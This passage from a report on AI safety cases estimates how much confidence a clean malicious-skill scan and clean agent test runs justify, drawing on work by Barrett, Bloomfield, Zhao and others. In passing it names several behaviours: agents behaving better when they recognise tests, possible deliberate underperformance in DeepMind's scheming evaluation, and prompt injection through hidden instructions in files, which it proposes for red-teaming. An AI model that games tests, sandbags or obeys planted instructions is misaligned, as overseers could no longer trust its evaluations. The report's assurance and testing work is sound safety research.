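5. The scanner passes at least 90% of sound skills. The evidence is a test on skills known to be sound.
6. Real malicious skills are as easy for the scanner to find as the planted faults. The company has no evidence for this yet.

The sixth statement is a side-claim, a condition that must hold for a step in the argument to work. Writing it down shows a reviewer which assumption to challenge.

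A defeater is a specific reason why the argument might fail. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater, such as a report that the skill had stolen someone's password, contradicts the claim. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, and an undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim. Most doubts about clean scans are undermining or undercutting defeaters.

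| Defeater | What it attacks | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Unscanned parts: the scanner read only 9 of 12 files in full | Statement 2 | Scan the other three files or remove them |
| Unknown miss rate: real attacks may be harder to find than planted ones | Statement 6 | A test on malicious skills from an independent source |
| Advance checking: the author may have run the same scanner before publishing | Statement 6 | A scan with rules the author could not have used |
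| Shared blind spots: other scanners may miss the same attacks | Any extra credit for the company's other clean scans | A test of the other scanners on skills that the first one missed |
| Later changes: the skill may have changed or downloaded new instructions | Statement 2 | A new fingerprint check and a block on downloads |
| Test recognition: the agent may behave better when it recognises a test | The 520 clean runs, not the scan | Replays of past releases, and several assumed values for the chance of recognition |

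The first defeater applies because the company's checklist recorded one partly read file and two unread ones. If the problem is equally likely to be in any of the 12 files, and the partly read file counts as unread, the miss rate rises from 7.2% to about 30%. The probability of malice after the clean scan is then 1.7%, above the limit. The advance-checking defeater matters even if the scanner reads every file. If one malicious author in ten had checked the skill first, the probability of malice would be just under 1% instead of 0.4%.

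Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is stricter about unresolved defeaters. Until someone refutes a defeater or fixes the problem, the claim it casts doubt on counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. Minor doubts may remain only if someone has assessed the risk and accepted it. Under this rule, the company must deal with the three files before it reports the 1.7%. Doing so would probably take an engineer less time than estimating their effect.

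### Putting a number on the whole argument

Barrett and colleagues tried to use Assurance 2.0 to measure confidence in a safety case for a frontier AI model. In Assurance 2.0, a team first builds a logically valid argument from strong evidence, then searches for defeaters, and finally decides whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

The method measures the strength of evidence by comparing confidence before and after it. A clean scan raises the company's confidence that its skill is not malicious from 95% to 99.6%. A worthless scan would leave it at 95%, which could still look impressive in a report that omitted the starting figure.

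Barrett and colleagues expanded part of the template that Feakins and colleagues criticise and used it for their calculation. The claim in that part was that a developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline. They split this into detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five and shutting the model down within one. Each of the three steps needed one probability for its evidence and another for a side-claim. One more side-claim connected the steps, which brought the total to seven probabilities.

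Assurance 2.0 offers two simple ways to combine such probabilities. The product method multiplies them, which assumes that they are independent. The other method adds up the doubts:

**confidence ≥ 1 − sum of the doubts**

This lower limit holds even if the doubts are related. With invented probabilities, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the three pieces of evidence, the product method gave 20% confidence. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the method that sums them gave a lower limit of zero. To reach 95% confidence by either method, each of the seven probabilities would have to be about 99.3%, and the example covered only a small part of one safety case.

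The company's argument has the same weakness. Suppose it is certain of the 5% starting probability but only 95% confident in each of the other five statements. The probability that all five are true could be as low as 75%. If the scan is worthless whenever one of them is false, the probability of malice is

0.75 × 0.4% + 0.25 × 5% = about 1.6%

Most of that comes from doubts about the argument. A better scanner would barely reduce it, but evidence for the sixth statement would.

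Barrett and colleagues also had trouble finding credible inputs. They tried a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, each playing an expert such as an economist. For seven of eight known defeaters, the panel's estimate of the chance that the defeater was valid fell between 62% and 73%, and repeated runs gave similar estimates. That consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

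The calculation can also score a thorough case below a sloppy one, because every extra statement with any doubt attached lowers the total. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) presents a newer method that accounts for how much the parts of an argument depend on each other.

### Objections to the numbers

Some safety engineers think such calculations shouldn't influence decisions at all. Barrett and colleagues cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, who found that advocates of numerical methods usually illustrated them with examples but rarely tested them, and that some methods gave implausible results. In interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

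Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method is different because it is cautious and applies numbers only to arguments that people have already judged sound. But they concede much of the objection by advising against relying on the absolute values and recommending that the numbers be used mainly to compare arguments or to find the weakest part of one.

One alternative is to count defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that gives the number resolved out of the number identified, such as four out of six. This avoids invented probabilities, but it gives every defeater equal weight. The score would be the same whether the company had not yet checked a fingerprint or did not know its scanner's miss rate.

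A safety case can also describe in words how strongly a result supports a claim. The reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* chose from five categories, ranging from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. Google DeepMind had tested whether its model could act stealthily and found that it mostly could not. The reviewers judged this to be moderate confirmation that the model lacked the highest human level of stealth on those tasks, but only weak confirmation that it lacked such stealth in real use. They also noted that Google DeepMind had not proved that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming.

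A mixture of numbers and words seems best for reporting a clean scan. The company should report the scanner's miss rate and specificity as numbers, because it can measure both. It has no comparable measurement of how closely planted faults resemble real attacks, so it should describe that uncertainty in words and show how the result changes under several assumptions.

### Starting from the least favourable beliefs

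Even with good measurements, how confident an assessor should be after a clean scan depends on what they believed before it. Most assessors can defend only part of that starting belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the agent fails at most once in 10,000 runs". Conservative Bayesian inference relies only on the part the assessor is willing to assert and assumes the least favourable starting belief consistent with it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) is an early formal treatment of the idea.

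Suppose the company wants to claim that its agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs. The 90% probability covers every failure rate from zero to 1 in 10,000. The least favourable assumption puts all of it at 1 in 10,000, the rate in that range at which a clean record is least likely. The other 10% covers all higher rates, and the least favourable assumption puts it just over 1 in 1,000, because a lower rate would satisfy the claim and the tests would be more likely to expose a higher one.

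Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove that this two-point belief is the worst case. Let θ be the starting confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and let p be the limit in the claim. After n clean runs,

**confidence in the claim ≥ θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]**

The table applies this to the company's claim, with ε at 1 in 10,000 and p at 1 in 1,000.

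| Starting confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Confidence in the claim after 520 clean runs, at least | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93.5% | 830 |
| 50% | 61.5% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 15.1% | 5,710 |

In the top row, nearly all of the 93.5% comes from the starting belief, so the company needs evidence for that belief, such as its record with similar agents. A strong starting belief can greatly reduce the testing needed. Zhao and colleagues calculate that self-driving cars would have to drive 69 million miles without a death to show they are as safe as human drivers, if the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the cars are 100 times safer. With 10% confidence, they would have to drive 476 million miles. A standard calculation that ignores starting beliefs gives 275 million.

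According to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), if an assessor starts out 95% confident that a system has no critical faults, a given number of hours without a failure makes about ten times as many further failure-free hours likely. Littlewood and Strigini found that, without such a prior belief, the system has only an even chance of running for the same number of hours again without a failure.

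With this method, if the assessor asserts nothing about rates below 1 in 10,000, no number of clean runs can support a claim of 1 in 20,000, because the true rate could still be exactly 1 in 10,000.

Whether a belief is conservative also depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst-case belief for one question, such as whether the failure rate is below a limit, can give an overoptimistic answer to another, such as the expected number of failures. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, report that even slight dependence between runs can have a large effect.

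According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a very long clean record can eventually lower confidence if the assessor can't rule out strong dependence between tests. Even a fairly reliable system should fail at some point, so a long enough run of successes starts to look as if each test is just repeating the last.

### How strong the evidence has to be

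The strength of evidence the company needs depends on what its mistakes would cost. By the cost rule in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, it should install the skill only if the odds of malice after the scan are at most 1 divided by the cost ratio, which is how many times worse it would be to install a malicious skill than to delay a sound one. Those odds are the starting odds multiplied by the scan's likelihood ratio, so

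**likelihood ratio ≤ 1 ÷ (cost ratio × starting odds)**

With a 5% starting probability of malice, or odds of 1 to 19, the company would need these results.

| Cost ratio | Highest acceptable likelihood ratio | Is a ratio of 0.08 low enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | Yes |
| 100 | 0.19 | Yes |
| 200 | 0.095 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.019 | No |

A likelihood ratio of 0.08 is low enough if a malicious skill would do no more than about 240 times as much harm as a delay. Reporting the result this way is useful because managers may find it easier to compare those harms than to choose an acceptable probability.

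The 520 clean runs look like much weaker evidence by this measure. Suppose the company starts with a 10% probability that its agent fails once in 1,000 runs and a 90% probability that it fails once in 10,000. Before any tests, deployment makes sense up to a cost ratio of 9. The clean runs, with a likelihood ratio of 0.63, raise that limit only to about 14.

The threshold can be demanding. If a regulator starts with even odds and considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as a delay, the likelihood ratio must be 0.01 or lower. Showing that a harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000 would then take 9,204 clean runs. Showing that it is 1 in 20,000 rather than 1 in 10,000 would take 92,097.

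The costs are estimates too, and a company could justify almost any decision by choosing them after seeing the scan results. It should write down the cost ratio and starting probability before the scan.

### A draft case for another coding agent

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) drafted a safety case for a situation much like the company's. Their fictional RobotCorp wants a coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one injury.

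The draft divides that 1 in 10,000 among three causes. Harm from human malice gets 1 in 20,000, while the agent's mistakes and its deliberate scheming get 1 in 40,000 each. The company could divide its own limit in the same way, so that a clean scan for malicious skills doesn't appear to cover exploitable flaws or everyday mistakes.

The draft lists 18 defeaters, and several apply to any clean test result. The model may recognise the tests, and tools or memory may give it abilities it lacked during testing. Two supporting claims also rely on the same testing method, so one flaw in it could undermine both.

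The authors could not make a case for deploying the agent as first planned. They added controls, including physical limits on the robots, and changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more safety work. They regard this as a success for the method. It is also a useful warning to a company that hopes to write a safety case around existing test results.

RobotCorp tried to reuse Google DeepMind's safety case for the underlying model, but that case assumed Google's internal oversight. It also covered only severe harm, which its reviewers took to mean losses above $1 billion. Customers get the model without Google's oversight, and a much smaller loss could ruin them. Barrett and colleagues recommend that model developers publish safety cases stating the conditions customers have to meet, as makers of other safety-critical components do.

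### What standards and developers say about clean results

Established safety standards give a clean record a formal but limited role. Zhao and colleagues note that IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and EN 50129, a railway signalling standard, include statistical evaluation of operational tests and arguments that a system is "proven in use". Standards in some industries also specify how much assurance a given level of risk requires. Frontier AI had no such standard when Barrett, Fox and colleagues wrote in 2025.

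*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a rule that Google made for itself and explained in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model stays below the alert threshold for a critical level of a dangerous capability, Google assumes that models it develops before the next regular round of testing will not reach that level either. Google therefore extends a clean result to models that nobody has tested yet.

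The reviewers object that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities involved, such as a model's awareness of its situation, because these make the product more useful. They recommend specifying in a safety case how long it is valid and what behaviour would invalidate it.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues argue that research on AI safety cases too often treats a system as safe because its developer found no problems before release. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development rather than because they didn't crash in tests. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality.

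That criticism is fair if a safety case relies entirely on clean results. The company can't change how its rented model was trained, but it can make safer design decisions, such as removing the agent's permission to delete branches. If the permission system works, that would do more to prevent unauthorised deletions than thousands of clean runs.

### What the company may cite, and until when

Kaur proposes a 22-field template for reporting red-team tests that found no harm. The table adapts the most important fields to the company's two clean results, assuming the company has now scanned the three missing files and found nothing. The thresholds use a cost ratio of 200.

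| Field | Scan of the skill | Test runs of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Version 1.4 of the skill is not malicious | The agent makes an unauthorised deletion less than once in 1,000 release tasks |
| Trials and failures | 40 planted faults, none missed | 520 tasks, no deletions |
| Dependence between trials | All the planted faults differ | Assumed to be none; not measured |
| Chance of detecting a real problem | At least 92.8%, if real attacks resemble the planted ones | 40.6%, if the agent fails once in 1,000 tasks |
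| Chance of a false alarm | At most 10% | 5.1%, if the agent fails once in 10,000 tasks |
| Likelihood ratio | At most 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Starting probability of a problem | 5% | 10% |
| Highest acceptable likelihood ratio | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| Probability of a problem afterwards | About 0.4% | 6.5% |

The company may cite the scan as evidence that the skill is probably not malicious if it also reports the 5% starting probability and the assumption about planted faults. It may not cite the scan to show that the skill has no exploitable flaws or that the agent will use it safely.

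The test runs support a weaker claim than the one in the table. If real tasks resemble the tests, we can be 95% confident that the agent fails less than about once in 174 tasks. Kaur's template also has a field for harms too rare to rule out with any practical number of clean runs. For these harms, the developer should state this limit and name the other evidence it relies on.

Neither result shows how the agent behaves when an attacker adapts to its responses. The red team has to test this on the agent with the skill installed. The team should try to make the agent publish code without approval, including by hiding instructions in files the agent reads. The team's report should include the number of campaigns and its results on a positive control.

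Each result should have an expiry date and a list of events that invalidate it sooner. *Defeater Cards* (2026) notes that defeaters can emerge throughout a system's life, including during audits and maintenance. RobotCorp's claim lasts three months. If the model, the software around it or its permissions change during that time, the agent can't add code to the company's products until someone rechecks the safety case.

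The two clean results expire for different reasons. If the skill's fingerprint changes, the scan no longer applies to the installed copy. A model update doesn't change the skill's files, so the scan can still be evidence that nobody made the skill malicious. But the 520 test runs no longer apply, because they were on a different agent.

The company may be able to count the old runs as partial evidence for the new version. Zhao and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference to a new version that is probably, but not certainly, at least as safe as the old one. Suppose the company started with 90% confidence in the old version and completed the 830 clean runs it needed for 95% confidence in its claim. If it is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, it needs about 240 more clean runs to make the same claim about the new version. If it is only 80% confident, it needs about 2,190,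 more than the old version needed.
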